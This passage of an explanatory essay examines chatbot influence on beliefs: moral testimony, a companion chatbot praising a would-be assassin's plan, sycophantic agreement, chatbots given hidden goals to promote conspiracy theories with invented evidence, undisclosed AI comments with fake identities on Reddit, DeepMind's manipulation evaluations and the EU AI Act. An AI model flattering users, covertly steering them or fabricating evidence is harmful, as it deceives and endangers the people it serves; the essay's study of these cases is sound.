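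A better reply comes from *Just the Facts*, in which GPT-4 lowered belief in conspiracy theories about as much when told to inform people as when told to persuade them. This suggests that operators could drop the instruction to persuade without losing much of the benefit. They could tell the chatbot to start from how rarely such theories turn out to be true, then raise or lower that estimate based on the evidence for the particular theory. Many particularists could probably accept this, since the evidence would still decide each case. The experiments included too few true theories to show whether a chatbot would judge them well.

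### Moral verdicts on a chatbot's word

Reliability is harder to define for moral judgements. Cognitivists think moral judgements are beliefs, as *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement* explains, while non-cognitivists think they are something else, such as attitudes. Goldman's standard applies only to beliefs, so on the non-cognitivist view it can't assess a moral judgement, only the factual beliefs behind it. If cognitivists are right and some moral beliefs are true, a chatbot's advice could be reliable, but there is no agreed list of correct answers to test it against.

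A chatbot's consistency limits how reliable it can be, though a perfectly consistent chatbot could still be wrong every time. If a chatbot approves of pushing the stranger off the bridge in 60 percent of conversations and rejects it in 40 percent, it can't be right more than 60 percent of the time, whichever answer is correct. So if trolley dilemmas have only one right answer, the inconsistent advice of the 2022 ChatGPT was unreliable.

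Some philosophers think that people shouldn't rely on others' moral verdicts even when those verdicts are reliable. Alison Hills argued for this in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). One of her examples is Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has realised that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a trustworthy friend, who says that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it.

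Eleanor may now have a true belief, but she lacks what *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) calls moral understanding. Hills describes this as a set of abilities, including explaining in one's own words why something is wrong and working out the answer in similar cases. People develop these abilities through practice and can't usually acquire them just by being told the answer. Hills also thinks an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone said it was right does the right thing without grasping why. Hills doesn't object to advice that people assess for themselves, and accepts that some people have such poor judgement that they would do better to follow someone else's.

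Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, replies that people often have good reasons to rely on a friend's moral judgement. In one of her examples, a couple planning a wedding wonder whether it is fair to ask the richer parents to pay more. The couple would gain from a yes, so a friend with no stake may judge better. Thinking about it longer on their own could give their bias another chance to influence them. *Testimony and moral understanding*, a short reply to Hills from 2013, accepts that relying on testimony is often less than ideal but denies that this makes it bad, or that ignoring reliable testimony would be better.

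Sliwa thinks Eleanor makes a mistake in taking a friend's word that eating meat is wrong, because the question is controversial. Another equally trustworthy friend might have told her it was fine, so one friend's opinion can't settle the question. The same applies to people who followed ChatGPT's advice on trolley dilemmas, since another conversation could have produced the opposite verdict. Newer models are more consistent on familiar dilemmas, but asking the same model again is more like asking the same friend twice than asking a second friend. Sliwa's argument about bias also doesn't support chatbots that take the user's side. The couple in her example need someone who doesn't share their interest in a particular answer, and a chatbot that agrees with them behaves as if it did.

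A conversation could give people moral understanding as well as a verdict. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* distinguishes cooperative testimony, which can lead to this understanding, from testimony that people simply defer to. The Hong Kong chatbot was secretly pushing for one answer, although it mostly asked questions and so might seem to offer cooperative testimony. ChatGPT's advice on the trolley dilemma influenced people no more with arguments than without them, so people may simply defer even when a chatbot gives its reasons. Hills's list of abilities suggests that a better test would be to ask people to explain their new verdict and then apply it to a similar case.

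A friend who gives moral advice can be held responsible for it. *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, a 2026 paper on what language models inherit from their training text, argues that a model carries traces of human testimony but, unlike a person who testifies, doesn't take responsibility for its statements. The company that runs the chatbot might take responsibility instead, but it usually hasn't seen the conversation.

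### False beliefs that start with the user

In the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, the chatbot supplied much of the false material. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler 2025, published in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2026) focuses more on false beliefs that a user brings to the conversation and then develops with the chatbot. It draws on the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking can extend beyond the head to tools and other people. In a well-known example, a man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up addresses in a notebook that does the job of his memory. Osler argues that delusions can be distributed in the same way between a person and a chatbot. Goldman limited the process that forms a belief to the nervous system, but on Osler's view the chatbot is part of that process.

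Osler's main case is Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had spent weeks discussing his plans with "Sarai", a companion chatbot made by Replika. When he said he was an assassin, the chatbot replied that it was impressed, and it called his plan wise. Osler thinks the chatbot was both a tool for recording and developing Chail's ideas and a companion whose agreement could make a private fantasy feel like a shared reality.

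After his arrest, doctors judged that Chail was suffering from psychosis. People with delusions often don't act on them. Osler suggests that the chatbot's agreement may have helped turn Chail's belief into action, but calls the idea speculative. A single case can't show that, since he might have done the same without a chatbot. But chatbots also respond to people this way in much more ordinary conversations.

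Osler gives the example of asking Claude how to recover a huge inheritance that one's mother has hidden in a Swiss vault. Claude accepted the story and suggested talking to her, researching Swiss law and hiring a lawyer, which could be sensible advice if the inheritance existed. Such a conversation is at best what Goldman calls conditionally reliable, because its conclusions can be only as good as what the user has said. Osler thinks the same could happen with someone convinced that an election was stolen. A chatbot could help them work out who did it and how, making the theory seem more coherent and therefore more believable.

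Developers can make chatbots less flattering and add fact-checking, but Osler doubts this will solve the problem. A chatbot can look up the temperature at which jet fuel burns, but usually not whether someone's mother has a Swiss vault or who started an argument at dinner. It could still express doubt about an unlikely story or ask how the user knows, and Osler may underestimate how much that would help. The debunking experiments suggest that people respond to a chatbot that questions what they say, though those participants were paid to take part and mostly didn't have delusions about their own lives.

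### What a user can check

An operator may instruct a chatbot to conceal its purpose, so asking the chatbot about its instructions doesn't settle whether it is reliable. Users can at least find out who the operator is and whether it has an interest in the answer.

Checking a few claims outside the chatbot can also help. In the second study by Costello and colleagues, 22.8 percent of GPT-4o's checkable claims were false when it promoted a conspiracy theory and 4.5 percent when it debunked one. If every claim had that chance of being false, a user who checked three at random would find at least one false claim in about 54 percent of promoting dialogues and 13 percent of debunking ones. Finding one is therefore a good reason for suspicion, but finding none is only mildly reassuring. With the truth constraint, three checks would expose a false claim in only about 17 percent of promoting dialogues.

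Users are more likely to notice paltering if they also search for objections to the conclusion, because a critic of the theory may mention what the chatbot left out.

Users who ask a chatbot about a personal conflict can check its verdict by starting a new conversation and describing the quarrel as the other person would. If the chatbot sides with whoever is telling the story, its verdict gives them no reason to think they were right. If it reaches the same verdict both times, it is consistent, though it may still be wrong. Users can then try to explain the verdict without the chatbot's help and apply it to a similar quarrel between other people. If they can't, they have probably taken the verdict on trust.

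Some things can be checked only with another person. Osler describes hearing a ringing noise and asking a partner whether they hear it too, to find out whether it is real or just tinnitus. A chatbot that knows about the noise only from the user's description can't answer that question.

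## Whether the influence counts as manipulation

A person can manipulate someone into believing something true. If a father falsely tells his daughter that wolves live in the old quarry, she will believe, correctly, that the quarry is dangerous, but he has tricked her. An honest adviser who relies on an outdated textbook can argue someone into a false belief without manipulating them. So a chatbot's reliability doesn't determine whether it manipulates people.

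"Manipulation" is usually a term of criticism, and many philosophers think there is something wrong with manipulation even when it does good. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) describes a man who manipulates a woman into keeping her resolution to leave an abusive partner. He may have been right to do it, but it would have been better to help her without manipulation. Philosophers disagree much more about what manipulation is.

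### Four definitions

One proposal is that manipulation bypasses reason, meaning that it works without the person's deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Taken strictly, this excludes most of what people ordinarily call manipulation, since guilt trips and exaggerated promises don't bypass deliberation altogether. A looser version counts any influence that isn't rational, but that includes too much. Someone who dresses well for a job interview hopes to make an impression that one day's clothes do little to justify, and few people would call that manipulation.

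Noggle proposed a different test in 1996. On this account, to manipulate people is to try to make their beliefs, desires, emotions or attention fall short of certain ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion does if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention does if someone dwells on a thing that matters little to their choice. Iago manipulates Othello, for example, by making him jealous without cause. Nagging is a standard counterexample, because a parent who gives in and buys a phone for a teenager who has begged for weeks may have no false belief or misplaced emotion. In 2025 Noggle widened the account to cover such cases, arguing that giving in against one's better judgement is also a mistake.

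Philosophers also disagree about whose ideals count. Noggle's 1996 version uses the influencer's own, so a person who sincerely spreads a false conspiracy theory isn't manipulating anyone. Other philosophers use an objective standard, by which that person might be manipulating people without knowing it.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. These may be biases that nearly everyone has, or personal ones such as a teenager's insecurity. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Lying is one form of manipulation on this account, but rational persuasion and coercion are not, because both are normally open. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) adapts the definition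 to AI. On its version, a system manipulates a user if it covertly steers them towards an objective hidden from them, whether or not it exploits a weakness. This is easier to apply to chatbots, since researchers can look for a secret instruction more easily than for an exploited weakness.

The usual objection is that some manipulation is open. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows an example in which a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York tells her all weekend that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes, until guilt makes her cancel the trip. She may know exactly what he is doing. Susser and colleagues suspect that people like the father are trying to hide their strategy and failing, and they argue that a person who knows about an influence can take it into account. Klenk replies that whether a car salesman manipulates a buyer should depend on what the salesman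 does, not on whether the buyer notices. Awareness also doesn't always protect people. Teng and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after the researchers warned them about the bias.

Klenk's own definition has two parts. Someone acts manipulatively if they:

- aim to get a person to do, think or feel something by some method, and
- disregard whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

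The father uses guilt because it works, and he would presumably have used it whether or not it showed his daughter a reason to stay at home. A manipulator may still care whether good reasons exist. Parents who bribe a small child to eat vegetables know why vegetables are good for the child, but they don't explain this by offering a bribe. Klenk accepts that this is manipulation and thinks it is often permissible, because he uses the word without implying blame. His definition is so broad that it even seems to include the well-dressed interview candidate. A critic who calls something manipulation in this sense must therefore still explain what is wrong with it.

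### Whether a chatbot can intend to manipulate

Most of these definitions require an aim or an intention, and it is unclear whether a program has either. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, separate intention from incentive. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. For example, a chatbot has an incentive to flatter if developers train it on users' ratings. But it may not learn to flatter if the training is too short or the data too limited.

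Carroll and colleagues therefore add a notion of intent that doesn't require a conscious mind. A system intends a behaviour if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. Such intent is hard to establish because several proposed tests depend on knowing what the system expects to happen and how much it values each outcome, which nobody can directly observe in a language model. But if the definition leaves intent out, a program that tries replies at random and once produces a manipulative one would count as a manipulator.

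Even among people, manipulation may require only a weak intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, which part of her seems to want, though she never consciously intends it. If Joan is manipulating her relatives, then manipulation doesn't require conscious intention.

Another approach is to look for intention or carelessness in the people behind the machine. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests considering, among other things, the designers' intentions, the product's purpose and, as in negligence law, its foreseeable effects. Klenk later took a different approach in *Rethinking Manipulation*, renaming carelessness "indifference" and replacing the manipulator's intention with a function, which a machine can have.

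Intent is hardly in question in the experiments on covert moral persuasion and on debunking and promoting conspiracy beliefs, because researchers wrote the chatbots' instructions and wanted people's answers to change. It is less clear when an ordinary chatbot flatters someone who has described a quarrel, since nobody told it to. Negligence seems the most useful standard there. Developers know that training on people's ratings can reward flattery, so they can fairly be blamed if they don't check for it. It is harder to blame anyone for manipulation over ChatGPT's trolley advice in 2022, because it didn't push people in a consistent direction, though one could call the advice careless in the everyday sense.

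### Google DeepMind's definition

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, avoid the problem of intent by defining manipulation in terms of what a chatbot writes. They define rational persuasion as output likely to change people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation is output likely to change people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to make them decide less well or less freely.

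The researchers also separate harm done by the process from harm done by the outcome. Manipulation always does some harm as a process, even if the person ends up better off. Rational persuasion doesn't, but its outcome can still be harmful, as when sound diet advice leads someone to develop an eating disorder.

El-Sayed and colleagues' list of persuasive techniques includes flattery, sycophancy, false identities, fake expertise and cherry-picking. Not everything on the list is manipulative in itself. Tailoring an argument to a person, for example, does little harm if the argument is good, but it also makes it easier to frighten someone prone to anxiety. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the line between manipulation and rational persuasion is hard to maintain in practice. A fitness coach, for example, may explain the proven benefits of exercise and shame a client about their body in the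 same session.

### The definitions applied to five cases

The table shows whether each of the main experiments counts as manipulation under each of the five definitions. "Unclear" means the answer depends on a disputed part of the definition or on details that differ between conversations. In the table, "promoting dialogue" refers to the version in which the chatbot could invent evidence.

| Case | Bypasses reason | Aims at faulty beliefs or emotions | Hidden and exploits a weakness | Careless about revealing reasons | Exploits biases or misrepresents |
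|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley advice | Unclear | No | No | No | Unclear |
| Covert moral persuasion | No | Unclear | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Agreeing chatbot | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Probably | Probably |
| Debunking dialogue | No | No | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Promoting dialogue | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The dialogue promoting conspiracy beliefs meets more of the definitions of manipulation than the other cases do. It fails only the definition that requires bypassing reason, because people believed the invented evidence and reasoned from it. This is a weakness in that definition, since few people would hesitate to call the dialogue manipulation.

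The verdict hardly changes if the chatbot has to mislead using only true statements. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who mentions recent crashes to keep a friend from boarding a plane. The crashes are real, but the friend now focuses too much on a small risk, which is a fault on Noggle's account. The missing context is hard to notice, which Susser and colleagues require for manipulation, and El-Sayed and colleagues include cherry-picking in their list of manipulation techniques.

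In the Hong Kong experiment, the chatbot posed as a neutral coach while secretly pushing for one side. Its questions raised relevant considerations, such as what the manager in the story knew. But the researchers chose which side it pushed based on the participant's rating, not on any view about what the manager deserved. If they would have used any method that changed the rating, they were careless in Klenk's sense. Noggle's test gives a less definite answer. The researchers weren't trying to lead anyone to a conclusion they thought was wrong, but they did have the chatbot draw attention mainly to one side's considerations, which might be enough to count as manipulation.

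Nobody was trying to influence anyone with the trolley advice, so the definitions that require an aim don't apply to it. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition might apply if people accepted a confident verdict to avoid working through a hard choice. ChatGPT's verdict influenced people just as much without its arguments, which fits that explanation but doesn't show that the advice was any more exploitative than a short answer from a friend.

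Judgements about whether a chatbot manipulates users by agreeing with them vary most, because they depend on intent and on whether the user was in the right. A chatbot doesn't mislead people who behaved well by telling them so. But if it would have told anyone the same thing, it isn't showing them a reason to think so, even when it is right.

### Is one-sided debunking rational persuasion?

The debunking dialogue is the hardest case to judge, because it relies mostly on accurate evidence but has its conclusion fixed in advance. If the operator openly says that the chatbot will argue against the user's theory, and the chatbot uses only true claims, there is a good case for calling the dialogue rational persuasion. Most of its effect depends on evidence and reasoning, and people can answer back. El-Sayed and colleagues quote the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote that an ideal discussion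 involves "no force except that of the better argument". Such a dialogue is about as close to that ideal as an experiment on persuasion is likely to get.

One objection is that a chatbot may manipulate people by leaving out relevant facts. A person can sincerely believe a conclusion and offer only sound reasons for it, yet hold back facts the listener would want to weigh, to make sure the listener gets the answer right. This steers the listener instead of reasoning with them. If someone who believes in a plot to kill President Kennedy has noticed a real gap in the official account, an honest partner would admit the gap. A chatbot instructed to lower that person's confidence in the plot may change the subject, because admitting the gap could work against its instructions.

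How serious this is depends on what people expect. People don't feel cheated when a defence lawyer leaves out the case for the prosecution, because everyone in court knows the lawyer's role and the prosecution also gets to speak. Most participants in the 2024 experiment didn't know that the chatbot was meant to argue for one side. Telling users its purpose would make it more like the lawyer, but they would still have to defend the theory on their own.

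Another objection is that a chatbot can outlast the person it is arguing with, because it never gets tired or annoyed and the person has limited time. El-Sayed and colleagues say that arguments in technical language the listener can't follow are manipulation "masked as rational persuasion", and the same might apply to arguments that come too fast to weigh. However, short replies worked about as well as long ones, and a single message kept most of the effect, which weakens the objection that chatbots persuade through the volume of their claims. Someone who keeps offering reasons after the other person has asked them to stop is overbearing, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doesn't classify even that as manipulation.

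The strongest objection is that the chatbot would have argued just as hard against a true theory. The philosopher Claudia Mills, quoted in the encyclopedia, writes that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason serves them as well as a good one. The 2024 instructions come close to this because they made no exception for real conspiracies. In Klenk's terms, the evidence revealed good reasons to most participants, but it isn't clear that the operator had made sure it would.

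In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney argues that AI should be held to stricter standards than people, and proposes a test for deception that doesn't depend on intent. Roughly, a statement is deceptive if it leads people away from what they would believe with more information and time to think. Talking someone out of a false theory normally wouldn't count as deceptive, but talking them out of a true one would, even if the chatbot behaved identically in both conversations.

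On balance, a chatbot that openly debunks a false theory in dialogue is using rational persuasion, though as an advocate rather than a neutral adviser. The problem is that its instructions would have it argue against any theory, even a true one. Operators could largely fix this by telling the chatbot to inform people and to concede what is true.

### False identities on Reddit

A chatbot can also give good arguments while deceiving people about who is speaking. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than a thousand LLM-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts didn't disclose the use of AI, and some comments claimed invented identities, including a man who had survived statutory rape, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement.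 For some replies, the researchers first used another LLM to guess the other person's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts.

The forum's rules required people to disclose AI-written comments. The moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended and made it public in April 2025. After strong protests, the researchers decided not to publish their results. In a draft, they had reported that the AI comments changed people's views three to six times as often as human comments did, judging by the "delta" marks users award when a comment changes their mind.

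A false identity weakens an argument only if the argument relies on it. If an undisclosed AI uses real spending figures to argue that a sugar tax would hit the poor hardest, readers are wrong about the author but can judge the argument as well as if they knew it came from an AI. If the comment instead begins "as a trauma counsellor, I have seen what this does to people", the invented career is part of the evidence. A reader who learns the truth should then discard the argument, not just think less of the author.

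On the hidden-influence view, both comments are suspect because readers had no easy way to find out that a research team was trying to change their minds. On Noggle's account, both comments give readers a false belief about the author, but only the counsellor's comment gives them a faulty reason to accept its conclusion. The distinction also applies to the experiment by Ballot and colleagues, in which people changed their minds more when they thought they were arguing with a human. The arguments were of the same kind whether or not the opponent was labelled human, so the false label seems to have added some persuasive force without adding any reasons.

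The Zurich researchers compared different ways of writing the comments, but they didn't compare the same comment with and without an invented identity, so the success rate in their draft can't show how much of the persuasion came from the arguments and how much from the deception. The success rate also can't justify the method. People in the conspiracy experiments had at least agreed to take part in a study, and the researchers who ran those experiments corrected what the chatbots promoting conspiracies had told them. The Reddit users had agreed to argue with strangers, but not to let researchers test AI persuasion on them.

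### How Google DeepMind tests for manipulation

AI developers have begun to test their models for manipulation before release. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine experiments by Google DeepMind on its model Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The experiments covered public policy, investments and health supplements.

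Two-thirds of the participants talked with the model, which had a secret goal, such as winning support for a policy. In half of these conversations it was also instructed to use manipulative techniques, and in the other half it was instructed not to deceive anyone or invent information. The remaining third of participants read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards, participants could act on their view, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus payment. The petitions, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants didn't know that until the end.

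An LLM searched the conversations about public policy for eight signs of manipulation, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, pressure to conform and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. At least one sign appeared in 30.3 percent of replies when the researchers had asked the chatbot to manipulate people, and in 8.8 percent when they hadn't.

More signs of manipulation didn't reliably mean more influence. On public policy, both versions of the chatbot strengthened people's existing views and won petition signatures more often than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. On investments, the manipulative version was better at strengthening a view people already leaned towards, but not at reversing one. On health, the manipulative version reversed more views than the other version or the cards did. The version without manipulative instructions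 strengthened people's views on health less often than the cards did. Results from India mostly differed from those in the other two countries, so a test in one country may not reliably predict the results in another.

These results fit the evidence from the debunking experiments that much of the persuasive effect comes from information. They don't show that manipulation is ineffective, because that depends on how manipulation is defined. Both versions of the chatbot concealed their goal, so on the hidden-influence view the researchers may have compared two kinds of manipulation. Some of the 8.8 percent may also not be manipulation. Many people think graphic warnings about smoking are entirely fair, even though they appeal to fear.

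The list of signs also omits invented evidence, paltering and flattery. When Costello and colleagues told the same model, Gemini 3 Pro, to promote conspiracy theories and allowed it to lie, 88.6 percent of its checkable claims were false. A search for the eight signs might find very little if the model presented those claims calmly, without guilt, fear or false promises. A chatbot that agrees with its users might also show few of the signs. Akbulut and colleagues worked with outside experts to choose the signs they considered the most important threats to people's ability to think for themselves, but a low score on them isn't evidence that a chatbot is honest.

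### What EU law prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, prohibits some manipulation by AI. It covers anyone who sells, supplies or uses an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
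- As a result, they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The word "purposefully" raises the problem of intent again. Before the Act was final, Matija Franklin, Philip Tomei and Rebecca Gorman proposed in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) judging whether a system's techniques were purposeful by its incentives, intent and covertness. This would exclude a system that manipulated someone by accident. They also warned against relying too much on covertness, because some manipulation, such as guilt-tripping, can be open. The European Commission published guidelines on the prohibition in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July. According to the guidelines, a system can use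 manipulative techniques even if no person meant it to, for instance because it learned them from its training data or from people's feedback. They also exclude lawful persuasion, which is open and respects people's freedom to decide, from the prohibition. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's courts have the final say.

Probably none of the five experiments would meet the whole test, even if all had taken place in the EU. They mostly measured opinions, and holding an opinion about a trolley problem or the moon landing isn't a decision that causes significant harm. The dialogue promoting conspiracy beliefs clearly used deceptive techniques, and the covert moral persuasion probably did, but neither is known to have led to a harmful decision. The Zurich comments plainly deceived people but would probably fall short for the same reason.

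Outside the laboratory, a chatbot that promotes conspiracy beliefs could meet the test fairly easily. If it invented evidence that doctors were hiding a cure for cancer, and a patient gave up treatment as a result, every condition would seem to be met. A chatbot that agrees with its user is a harder case. It might encourage someone to break with their family over a grievance that a more candid adviser would have questioned, but a court would have to decide whether agreement is a manipulative technique and whether the person would have left anyway. Debunking conspiracy beliefs using only accurate claims would normally count as lawful persuasion. The trolley advice would hardly meet the test unless someone relied on similar advice in a real emergency and a court found the technique manipulative.

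The requirement of significant harm excludes ordinary advertising and argument from the law, but it also excludes influence that slightly harms a great many people. *Manipulation and the AI Act* gives the example of an app that keeps someone scrolling when they meant to do the laundry. Losing one evening this way is trivial, but the hours can add up to years. Akbulut and colleagues measured smaller harms than the Act requires, partly because they couldn't ethically cause serious ones and partly because small harms to individuals may add up across a society. If a popular chatbot made millions of people slightly less willing to apologise, it might never cause a decision harmful enough for a regulator to prohibit it.
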